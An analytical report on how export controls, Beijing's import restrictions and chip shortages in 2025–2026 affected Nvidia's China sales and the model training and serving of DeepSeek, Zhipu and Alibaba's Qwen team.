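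Another condition applies if the buyer rents out its H200s. The exporter must then verify that neither the buyer nor the companies renting the chips will transfer model weights trained on them to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a lab from training a model on rented H200s and publishing its weights for anyone to download. The rule doesn't mention published weights, so it is unclear how BIS would treat this. The condition would not apply to a lab that owned its chips and didn't rent them out.

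Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the policy by saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The strategy depended on China wanting the chips, but David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026).

### Beijing holds back the H200

Nvidia received its first H200 licence in February 2026. It covered small amounts for specific customers, and Nvidia did not know whether China would let the chips in. By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. On 14 July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

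Every purchase also needed approval from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. The Information reported in July that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for serving models. This rationing made sense because Chinese chips lag furthest behind Nvidia's in training, but it would give little relief to the cloud companies serving open-weight models.

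The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to two anonymous sources in a Financial Times report summarised by Tom's Hardware in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. The US government had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company. Chinese regulators wanted most of the chips kept off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

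By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had reached the mainland through intermediaries, but Beijing had still not approved large imports. American licence rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any H200 that reached Hong Kong lawfully had already met those rules.

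The figure of 600,000 is uncertain. Nvidia's sales of H200s and other licensed chips to China came to less than $3.3 billion in the six months to late October. For 600,000 chips, that is less than $5,500 each, far below any plausible price. If the figure is right, Nvidia probably still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong or had recorded their sale elsewhere. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, which fits the first explanation.

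On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Beijing's refusal is the obvious explanation, but Nvidia may also have had its own reasons to stop, as it was under political pressure at home. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke of "national security dynamics" that were changing its market (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)), and its board set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls.

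### What Nvidia sold, and its share of the market

The table compares Nvidia's lawful sales of these chips to China with its worldwide data-centre revenue. The figures for the last two quarters come from Nvidia's accounts and Kress's remarks to investors.

| Period | Sales to China | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January to 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s, before the licence requirement | 12% |
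| August 2025 to January 2026 | About $60 million of H20s | About 0.1% or less |
| 27 April to 26 July 2026 | Less than $0.9 billion, mainly H200s | Under 1% |
| 27 July to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed chips, mainly H200s | 2.2% |
| From 26 October 2026 | None in Nvidia's forecast | 0% |

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, estimates that it was 55 percent for 2025 as a whole (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*, The Straits Times). Both figures can be right if Huang meant new sales after the ban, because Wang's includes the billions of dollars' worth of H20s sold early in the year. "Zero" was also a slight exaggeration by autumn 2026, when Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in one quarter.

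Chinese companies could keep using the Nvidia chips they had bought earlier and rent others abroad, so Nvidia's low share of new sales doesn't mean they had stopped using its chips.

### How much of the shortage came from Beijing

In the spring and early summer of 2025, US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the additional H20s they wanted. The controls don't explain the shortage of H200s in China in 2026, because Beijing let in far fewer than Washington had licensed.

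Orders and prices suggest that Chinese companies didn't share their government's reluctance about Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the US rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by then, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' anonymous sources. A lab without its own stock of chips has to pay these higher prices, directly or through its cloud provider.

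Beijing could have substantially increased Chinese companies' computing power by approving imports of the chips in Hong Kong. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that these companies would have access to the equivalent of about one million H100s in overseas data centres at the end of 2026. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so 600,000 of them would provide about 60% as much computing power.

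Beijing was only partly responsible for the shortage of 2026, because Washington never allowed sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. A B300 has about 3.5 times the TPP of an H200, so Chinese labs would still have had much weaker chips than their American competitors even if every H200 had arrived.

The second is that Beijing's policy was partly a response to the controls. In April 2025, Chinese companies suddenly lost access, without warning, to a chip that Nvidia had designed specifically to comply with US rules. A government that has seen this happen has good reason to discourage reliance on the next permitted chip, even if it is better than anything made in China. But China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years before that, so it might have limited Nvidia's sales anyway. No one can say how strict it would have been without the American controls.

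The cause of the shortage also differs by chip. US controls caused the lack of Blackwell chips and stopped H20s from arriving between April and July 2025. Beijing's decisions were the immediate reason most H200s didn't arrive, and probably the main reason so few H20s sold after August 2025. The effect on labs that needed chips in 2026 was much the same either way, because Chinese manufacturers couldn't fill the gap quickly. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank Investment Banking Group, said buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

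## Turning to Chinese-made chips: DeepSeek V4 and Zhipu's GLM

Chinese labs that can't get enough Nvidia chips have one main domestic alternative, the Ascend line, which Huawei designs and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes. DeepSeek now handles some customer requests on Ascend chips, and Zhipu supports them for its GLM models. There is much less evidence that either company has trained a large language model on Ascend chips.

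### The reports about R2

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a successful training run of R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. According to these sources, Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for serving.

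This fits the earlier report that Liang wasn't satisfied with R2's performance, since problems with the training run could well have led to a disappointing model. If the Financial Times was right, Beijing's push for Chinese chips delayed DeepSeek by several months in 2025, on top of any time it lost to the American ban on the H20. DeepSeek's next models kept the V3 name.

### V3.2: more from an old pretraining run

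DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. According to its paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its engineers continued training an updated version of V3 rather than pretraining a new model. They used 944 billion tokens, about 6 percent of the 14.8 trillion they had used for V3.

The main change was to attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. Ordinary attention compares every token with all earlier tokens, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. V3.2 adds a small component, an indexer, that uses little computation to score the relevance of every earlier token. The model then does the full calculation for only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, less than 2 percent of a 128,000-token conversation.

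DeepSeek estimated the savings by measuring its own service, which ran on H800s. So the company was still using the H800 to serve users two years after the United States banned new sales of the chip to China.

DeepSeek also used far more compute for reinforcement learning. Its post-training budget was more than 10 percent of the compute used for pretraining, up from 0.2 percent for V3, not counting the reinforcement learning behind R1. If the 10 percent refers to V3's original pretraining run, the new budget was more than 266,000 GPU-hours.

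DeepSeek's researchers write in the paper that V3.2 knows less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less total compute, which they planned to fix with more pretraining. They also write that the gap between open and closed models seemed to be widening, and attribute this to too little compute in post-training, inefficient attention, and weaker performance as agents on long tasks that require using tools.

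A lab has some interest in blaming a shortage of compute rather than its own methods. But the claim about knowledge is specific enough to check against V4, for which DeepSeek used more compute.

### V4: a larger model that needs less work per token

DeepSeek (2026) released an open-weight preview of V4 in two sizes, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, on 24 April 2026. The table compares them with V3.2, using figures from the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The last row gives each model's score, before any post-training, on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions. DeepSeek ran the tests itself.

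| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion for the original V3 | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
| Operations per token in a conversation of one million tokens, relative to V3.2 | 100% | 10% | 27% |
| Memory for the record of that conversation, relative to V3.2 | 100% | 7% | 10% |
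| Score on factual questions | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |

DeepSeek did not publish a training cost for V4 as it had for V3. A rough estimate is possible, because the work per token grows more or less in line with the number of parameters in use. V3's pretraining took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so for V4-Pro:

3.7 × 10²⁴ × (49 ÷ 37) × (33 ÷ 14.8) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

That is about three times as much as V3. The same calculation for V4-Flash gives about three-quarters of V3's total. Training V4-Pro on V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have taken about 160 days, so DeepSeek probably used more chips or better ones.

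The scores fit what DeepSeek had written about V3.2. V4-Flash took roughly as much pretraining compute as V3 and scored about as high, while V4-Pro took three times as much and scored nearly twice as high. V4-Pro also has more parameters in which to store facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute. After post-training, V4-Pro scored 57.9 on the same test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 46, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 about 45.

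V4 saves compute mainly by compressing the running record that the model keeps of each conversation. It uses two methods, in alternating layers:

- **Light compression:** The model merges the records of every 4 tokens into one entry. An indexer like the one in V3.2 then picks the most relevant entries, 1,024 of them in V4-Pro and 512 in V4-Flash.
- **Heavy compression:** The model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. A conversation of one million tokens shrinks to about 7,800 entries.

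In both kinds of layer, the model also reads the most recent 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words tend to matter most. DeepSeek also stores the compressed records on disk, so when a new request begins with text the system has already processed, such as a long document, the chips don't have to process it again.

DeepSeek also saves memory by storing the experts that the router chooses from as 4-bit numbers. These experts hold nearly all of V4-Pro's parameters, so the whole model needs about 0.8 terabytes of memory instead of the 1.6 it would need at 8 bits.

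These savings help on any chip, and they are one reason a weaker chip can serve a model of this size at all.

### Serving V4 on Ascend

The evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips can serve V4 is strong. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that DeepSeek had run part of its own paid service on Huawei chips since the day V4 was released. Only Huawei's and Nvidia's software ran V4 well on that day. When V3 and R1 came out, only Nvidia's software worked immediately.

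A few hours after the release, Huawei held a livestream to explain how its engineers had adapted their chips to V4. It claimed that its whole range of supernodes, which are large groups of chips with fast links between them, fully supported running the model. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China's AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, in the South China Morning Post, that Huawei and DeepSeek had worked together closely before the release. The market research firm TrendForce says the Chinese chip maker Cambricon also supported V4 from the first day.

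DeepSeek's own technical report has one passage about tests on Ascend, and it concerns communication between the chips that hold the experts. DeepSeek had already overlapped this communication with calculation when it trained V3. For V4, its engineers divided the experts into small groups called waves. The chips start calculating as soon as the data for one wave arrives, while they are still receiving data for the next wave and sending back the results of the previous one.

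The engineers tested this method on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that it made serving 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a good conventional program. The speedup reached 1.96 times when quick responses matter most, as in generating attempts for reinforcement learning. The report gives these figures for the two platforms together, so they don't show how an Ascend chip compares with an Nvidia one. DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version of the program at the time.

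The passage also contains a useful rule for how fast the links need to be. In V4-Pro, sending one token to one expert takes about 132 million operations and moves about 21,500 bytes. If the chips calculate while the data is moving, the links stop being a bottleneck once

operations per second ÷ bytes per second ≤ 132 million ÷ 21,500 ≈ 6,144

An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second at its peak, so it needs links of about 320 gigabytes per second. It has 450 in each direction. The H800 has only 200, which would limit it at full speed, although chips rarely reach their peak. A chip with slower arithmetic needs proportionally slower links. This helps a lab limited to weaker chips, provided that all the experts are on chips that share the fast links, which a supernode makes possible.

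### Did DeepSeek train V4 on Ascend?

Press reports differ on the role of Ascend chips in training V4. Fortune's *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used them to train the model. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips* went further and claimed that training on Ascend let DeepSeek avoid Nvidia's supply chain entirely.

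DeepSeek's English announcement doesn't make this claim, and the technical report's pretraining chapter doesn't name any chips. Chow and Chen describe Huawei's work on V4 as support for running the model, and note that leading Chinese models still rely on American chips for training. TrendForce mentions sample code for training V4 on Ascend supernodes, but that code is for fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model with a little extra training.

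A figure title in a report by the Chinese brokerage Soochow Securities (2026) gives an account in between, in which Ascend chips were used in training V4-Flash while DeepSeek was still adapting V4-Pro for training on Chinese chips. This is plausible, because V4-Flash is cheaper to train and a natural first test for new hardware. But a brokerage report that recommends shares is weak evidence of how a private lab trained its models.

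The technical details in DeepSeek's report suggest that it used Nvidia chips. According to the report, DeepSeek's engineers replaced Nvidia's standard matrix-multiplication library with their own throughout, so that pretraining, post-training and serving would give identical results. They checked new programs bit for bit against versions written by hand in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. They also cite features of Nvidia's processors to explain several design choices.

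DeepSeek published Ascend versions of six of its main software libraries on 30 September 2026, five months after releasing V4 (Shan and Patel, 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*). It may well have had private versions earlier. Still, DeepSeek most likely trained V4-Pro on Nvidia chips, some of which US officials allege were smuggled, and used Ascend chips for at most part of V4-Flash's training.

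### Why training is harder to move than serving

Much of a chip's speed comes from its software. Engineers write kernels, small programs that each carry out one kind of calculation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Nvidia has built up kernels and tools for CUDA over many years. Huawei began publishing the source code of CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, in August 2025 to attract more developers.

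V4's unusual design would normally require hundreds of small operations. DeepSeek's engineers combined these into a smaller number of large custom kernels. Anyone who wants to run the model fast on another chip has to rewrite those kernels.

Shan and colleagues measured V4-Pro's speed on the MI355X, a leading chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD. On the day the model came out, it ran at only one or two tokens per second for each user. AMD's engineers replaced generic kernels with specialized ones, and 26 days later the same chip produced more than 100 times as much text. One of Nvidia's own serving programs also had a kernel written for a model width of 4,096 numbers, as in V4-Flash, but V4-Pro's width is 7,168. For more than a week, the program ran V4-Pro without crashing but produced nonsense.

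Training needs more of these kernels than serving does, because the chips have to calculate changes to the weights as well as the model's predictions. An error too small to notice in a single answer can also build up over weeks of training.

Hardware failures also disrupt long training runs much more than they disrupt serving users. If each chip breaks down once in 50,000 hours, or almost six years, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have one failure every five hours on average. When the cluster is serving users, a failure affects only the requests on that chip. In pretraining, all the chips work on the same step, so they all have to stop and go back to the last saved copy of the model. If the chips failed five times as often, the run would be interrupted every hour on average. The Financial Times report on R2 mentioned industry complaints about unstable chips, slower links and weaker software.

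DeepSeek had trouble training V4 despite its experience. The model's prediction error jumped several times, and the jumps recurred even after engineers went back to an earlier copy. They traced the jumps to extreme values in the layers that contain the experts. They fixed the problem by capping those values and letting a slightly older copy of the model choose the experts. Using the older copy made each step take about 20 percent longer, so they did this only after a jump.

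To find causes like these, DeepSeek had made its calculations repeatable down to the last bit. If rerunning a step gives a different result, the fault is in the hardware or software; otherwise it is in the model. On a new type of chip, engineers would have to establish this repeatability from scratch before they could trust a run that costs millions of dollars.

Huawei's newest generation of chips, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions that use the same processor with different memory. The 950PR is cheaper and suits processing long questions. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant for generating text and for training. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027, partly because of pressure from Beijing.

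### Too few chips to serve V4-Pro

DeepSeek also needed more Ascend chips than it could get. When it released V4, it warned that V4-Pro's throughput, the amount of text its service could generate, would be limited until Huawei shipped Ascend 950PR supernodes in large numbers in the second half of 2026. It charged up to 12 times as much for V4-Pro as for V4-Flash, citing limited high-end computing power, according to a Reuters report carried by Digital Pakistan. A million tokens of output cost $3.48 on V4-Pro and $0.28 on V4-Flash. DeepSeek expected to lower V4-Pro's price once Huawei produced more chips.

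The price cut came sooner than that. DeepSeek had been offering a 75 percent discount that was due to end on 31 May, and in late May it made the discount permanent (Zhang, *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*). The price of a million output tokens fell from 24 yuan to 6 yuan, or about $0.83. DeepSeek didn't say whether a better supply of Ascend chips had made this possible (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut*, 2026).

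Huawei's chips probably don't explain the whole cut, since the large shipments weren't due until the second half of the year. Better software could account for some of it. Shan and colleagues found that software improvements alone raised the output of Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, by about 1.7 times on V4-Pro between the model's release and 5 June, for the same electricity. DeepSeek's own engineers probably had less left to gain because they knew the model better.

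V4-Pro's original price may also have been meant to hold down demand. The model uses 3.8 times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash but cost 12 times as much, far more than the extra computation would justify. After the cut, it cost about three times V4-Flash's launch price, much closer to the difference in computation.

The shortage continued into November. On 15 November 2026, users reported new restrictions in DeepSeek's app and on its website, which the service attributed to limited capacity (TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026)). Yicai's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) reports that some people hit a daily limit after less than two hours of use. The longest text users could paste in fell to about 40,000 characters, and the app stopped supporting long conversations after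 more than seven days of inactivity, or three for some users.

These limits began four days before the US rule on overseas data centres took effect, so the rule probably didn't cause them. Lower prices and growing demand partly explain them. The slow supply of Chinese chips also helps explain them, if the Maybank analyst Benjamin Ho is right that DeepSeek and other buyers were waiting more than a year for the latest ones.

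### What Liang told investors

Liang gave a rare account of DeepSeek's hardware at a four-hour meeting with investors. The meeting took place on 20 May and its minutes leaked in late July 2026, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence*. Liang told the investors that compute was the biggest gap with the United States and that CUDA's hold on developers was weakening.

According to the minutes summarised in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek. That was nearly eight times the number of H800s in V3's training cluster, though larger internet companies got more. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He described DeepSeek's spending on Huawei mainly as a way to support a Chinese hardware industry.

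These remarks weaken the idea that DeepSeek had moved to Ascend by then. Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei's chips but gave few specifics, which would be odd if his company had released a model trained entirely on them just four weeks earlier. The investors weren't convinced either, and asked more questions about training on Chinese chips than about anything else.

The leaked minutes are a second-hand record, and Liang was trying to raise money, so he had reason to make DeepSeek's chip supply sound secure. The admission about noncompliant chips is harder to explain as salesmanship, because it exposed DeepSeek to legal and political trouble. Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused the funding round.

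The minutes also help to explain why the November shortage affected free users. Liang wants to spend the vast majority of DeepSeek's resources on research into more general machine intelligence and showed little interest in consumer products, which DeepSeek had considered closing in 2025. A company with those priorities would naturally limit its free users first when chips run short.

### Zhipu: on the Entity List since January 2025

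BIS put Zhipu and several of its subsidiaries on the Entity List in January 2025. It accused the company of helping modernise China's military through its AI research, which Zhipu disputed. Zhipu's suppliers have needed a licence since then, while other Chinese companies could buy the H20 without one for another three months.

Zhipu has publicized its use of Chinese chips more than DeepSeek has. It says it trained GLM-Image, an image-generation model released in January 2026, entirely on Ascend chips, though that model is far smaller than its main language models. For GLM-5, the large language model it released in February, Zhipu listed Ascend and several other Chinese makes as chips that could serve it. This resembles DeepSeek's pattern of using Chinese chips to serve large models and train a small one.

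Zhipu also lacked enough computing power to serve its models. In January 2026 it limited daily sales of subscriptions to its coding service to about a fifth of their earlier level. Coding is especially demanding because an assistant repeatedly reads long files as it works, the kind of job that chips like the H20 do worst.

However, rationing doesn't prove that export controls were to blame. Gordon points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, which can buy any chip Nvidia makes, also raised prices and limited usage in spring 2026 to cope with demand. Zhipu and its Chinese rivals faced the same surge in demand with fewer ways to expand capacity.

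Zhipu released GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. Improving an existing model is much cheaper than pretraining a new one, as DeepSeek had found with V3.2.

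Zhipu had meant to release GLM-5.5 that month, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many. If the same share of them is active for each token, pretraining it on the same amount of text would take about four times the compute. Two people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Zhipu had missed its date.

One of the two said the delay was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The same person said that Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new US rule on overseas computing could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. If so, Zhipu had been counting on rented Nvidia chips abroad to train its largest model, whatever it had achieved with Ascend.

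Zhipu didn't immediately respond to the newspaper's request for comment, so the explanation depends on a single anonymous source. It also leaves unclear how much of the delay came from blocked distillation. The rule took effect on 19 November, too late to explain much of why the model wasn't ready that month.

Distillation can partly replace compute, though. A lab that collects good answers from a stronger model needs fewer attempts of its own in reinforcement learning to reach the same level. When American companies block distillation, Zhipu needs more chips to compensate, and the November rule makes chips harder to rent.

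## Alibaba's Qwen: dividing scarce chips between cloud customers and research

Alibaba is far richer than Zhipu or DeepSeek, runs its own cloud and owns a chip designer, T-Head. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 50.5 billion yuan (about $7.6 billion), most of it on cloud infrastructure, according to Phoenix Finance's *AI Business Is Booming, but Alibaba Has to Recalculate* (2026). The Qwen team was still short of computing power because Alibaba's cloud customers and its own apps need the same chips.

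### What Lin Junyang said in January 2026

At the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026, a moderator asked Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), then Qwen's technical lead, how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. In the English transcript, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), Lin puts US compute "1–2 orders of magnitude ahead", or ten to a hundred times as much. He thought the way American labs used it mattered more. He said OpenAI and others put huge amounts into next-generation research, while the Chinese side was "barely keeping up with daily delivery", which took most of its compute.

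The abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) matches this, except that Lin says US compute "may" be that far ahead. He gave no measurements, and it isn't clear whether he was describing Alibaba or Chinese labs in general. "Delivery" is also vague, but it probably covers both work for cloud customers and the models the team had to supply for Alibaba's own products.

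Lin put the odds of a Chinese company leading at 20 percent and called that optimistic. Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports his estimate as "less than 20%" for a narrower outcome, a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tencent, told the same panel that a Chinese company was highly likely to lead, but only if China got past its hardware bottlenecks.

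Lin also saw some benefit in scarcity. He said rich labs can waste chips, while poor ones have to tune their algorithms and hardware to each other. He left Qwen on 4 March 2026, and several core colleagues followed, according to EqualOcean (2026). His farewell post gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the chip shortage played a part.

### Who gets the chips first

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had already described the shortage from the customers' side. He told analysts in November 2025 that Alibaba Cloud was bringing AI servers online much more slowly than orders were growing, and that the backlog kept getting longer. When one of them asked how the company divided its resources, Wu gave an order of priority, which appears in Momentum Asia's *Alibaba Q2 FY2026 earnings call transcript minutes*:

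1. Training Qwen's base models, because better models create new uses that customers will pay for.
2. Bailian, the platform where Alibaba sells access to models. It can serve customers around the world, which helps to keep its servers busy day and night.
3. Alibaba's own apps and its other cloud customers. Customers who also buy storage and other services come ahead of those who only want to rent GPUs.

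This is hard to reconcile with Lin's complaint two months later that delivery took most of the compute. Wu may have been describing which group gets chips first rather than how many each group gets. Training the next Qwen release may also count as delivery, since it has a deadline and customers waiting for it. In that case, speculative research, which may never lead to a product, would be the work that gets less compute. DeepSeek, by contrast, let its researchers use the training cluster freely.

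Qwen's experiments had been constrained for years. Lin told the summit that the team didn't have the compute to run every pretraining experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, so it tested ideas on a 1.8-billion-parameter model, which needs roughly a quarter of the compute to train on the same text. However, a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one.

In November 2025, Wu blamed the shortage on chip factories and makers of memory, storage and processors, which he said couldn't expand as fast as worldwide demand for AI. He didn't mention export controls. He expected the problem to last at least three years, and said American cloud companies were also running GPUs several generations old at full capacity. But those companies could order the newest chips, which Alibaba couldn't.

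By August 2026, Wu saw no major easing of the shortage before 2030, according to Guancha's *AI Compute Spending Expected to Pay Back Within Three Years* (2026). Toby Xu, the finance chief, said that V100s bought in 2018 and A100s bought in 2020 were still running at close to full load, as Li Jia reports in *Alibaba Call: Annualised AI Revenue Passes 49.5 Billion*. US officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the slow V100 in 2022. The shortage hurt customers and researchers more than it hurt Alibaba's profits, because it let the company charge more. The cloud division's operating margin rose from 11.6 percent to 14.5 percent in the following quarter.

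### Aegaeon: many small models on one chip

Alibaba Cloud offers many models, and most of them get few requests. A model has to be in a chip's memory before it can answer, so a provider that wants to respond promptly keeps at least one chip ready for each model. The chips reserved for rarely used models sit idle most of the time. Xiang, Li and colleagues at Peking University and Alibaba found that 17.7 percent of the GPUs in the company's model marketplace handled only 1.35 percent of the requests. In 2025 they published *Aegaeon*, a system for sharing such chips among models.

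Sharing is harder than it sounds, because even a rarely used model is busy more often than one might expect. If requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second, and each takes T seconds to answer, then

share of time the model is busy = 1 − e^(−λT)

Suppose there are 100 models, each model gets one request every 30 seconds on average, and each answer takes 15 seconds. Then λT is 0.5 and each model is busy 39 percent of the time, so about 39 models are working at a typical moment. A system that lets every answer finish before the chip changes models therefore needs about 39 chips, plus some spare ones for busy periods, which works out to fewer than three models per chip.

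Aegaeon can switch a chip between models in the middle of an answer because the chip generates text faster than people read it. Suppose a chip generates 50 tokens per second for a user and the service has to display 10 per second. Two seconds of work produce enough text for ten seconds of reading, which leaves the chip eight seconds to run other models. If switching took no time, one chip could serve five models at once. With half a second for each switch, it could serve four, and the 39 busy models would fit on about ten chips.

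If each switch between models took eight seconds, the chip could serve only one model, so most of the engineering went into making switches faster. Changing models normally means restarting the serving software, loading the new weights and clearing up fragmented memory. Aegaeon keeps the software running and manages the chip's memory directly. It also copies the record of each unfinished conversation to the server's ordinary memory and brings it back when that model's turn comes. These changes cut the switching overhead by 97 percent, and a single GPU could serve up to seven models.

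Users have nothing to read while they wait for the first word of an answer, so Aegaeon uses separate chips for processing questions and for writing answers. The chips that process questions handle requests for the same model together where possible, so they switch between models less often.

In a test of about three months in Alibaba's marketplace, the number of GPUs needed for dozens of models fell 82 percent, from 1,192 to 213. The South China Morning Post reported that the GPUs were H20s.

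A heavily used model wouldn't benefit in the same way. Suppose it gets 20 requests per second and each takes 15 seconds. Then λT is 300, and the model is practically never idle. Its chips generate tokens for hundreds of other users between one user's tokens, so adding a second model would only slow down the first. Training has no idle time to share either, since a training run uses its chips around the clock.

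The saving across Alibaba's cloud is therefore much smaller than 82 percent. If all the chips serving rarely used models could be shared as well as those in the test, the company would free 82 percent of 17.7 percent, or about 15 percent of the marketplace's GPUs. That is still a useful gain from software alone, but the same idle chips can be freed only once, while demand for the popular models keeps growing.

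### Open models and closed ones

Alibaba doesn't release the weights of every Qwen model. In the Qwen3 generation, it released models with up to 480 billion parameters but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion, only through its own services. It had done the same with Qwen2.5-Max.

The clearest link between compute and Qwen's publishing is in its small models. Lin told the summit that the team built the 1.8-billion-parameter model only because it needed one that used little compute for experiments. A younger colleague suggested releasing it so that students without many chips could do research and graduate on time. Lin thought the model was almost unusable and didn't see the point, but he was persuaded. Phone makers later asked for a model between 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen expanded the range.

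Commercial motives explain why Alibaba keeps its largest models closed more simply than a lack of chips does. Alibaba sells computing time, and a strong model that customers can't get elsewhere lets it charge more for each scarce chip. The smaller open models still bring developers to Qwen, and some of those developers become cloud customers. Lin didn't cite a chip shortage as a reason for keeping the largest models closed, and it would be an odd one, because Alibaba has to supply the chips for every request to a closed model. A company that only wanted to relieve its shortage would publish its largest models first.

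### The call of 19 November 2026

Wu sounded more cautious on the day the US rule on overseas data centres took effect. He told analysts that computing policy had changed greatly in various regions, and that Alibaba might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity (measured by the electricity the centres can draw) worldwide by 2032. Capital spending might also fall somewhat, according to TMTPost's *Target of More Than 20 GW of Global Data Centres May Be Lowered*. A year earlier, Xu had said that the company's plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years might be too small.

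Wu also gave a growth target of 30 to 45 percent for cloud revenue in the financial year starting in April 2027. Revenue had just grown by 53 percent, and *Food Delivery Is Over, Alibaba Throws Its Money at AI* (Wang Hanxing, 2026) describes the range as a cut from an earlier 50 percent. The cloud division took in 61 billion yuan in the quarter, or about 244 billion at an annual rate. On that base, 50 percent growth would add 122 billion yuan, and 30 to 45 percent would add 73 to 110 billion. So the company was giving up between a tenth and two-fifths of the growth it had expected, for at least a year.

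Wu attributed the lower target to the new rule and to uncertainty in the supply chain. This explanation is plausible, although a chief executive announcing slower growth has an incentive to blame Washington. Demand hadn't weakened. Eastmoney's *AI Compute Still in Short Supply Worldwide* (2026) reports that Wu said compute was still short worldwide and especially tight in China. Alibaba had also been using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, reportedly including some in Malaysia. The size of the effect is much less certain. The rule was three days old, and Wu said that Alibaba was still working out what it meant for the overseas cloud business.

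Alibaba's own apps competed for the same chips. The division that combines the Qwen researchers with the consumer and office apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the quarter on revenue of 4.4 billion, compared with a loss of 3.4 billion a year earlier. The company attributed this to higher AI spending and the cost of running the Qwen app.

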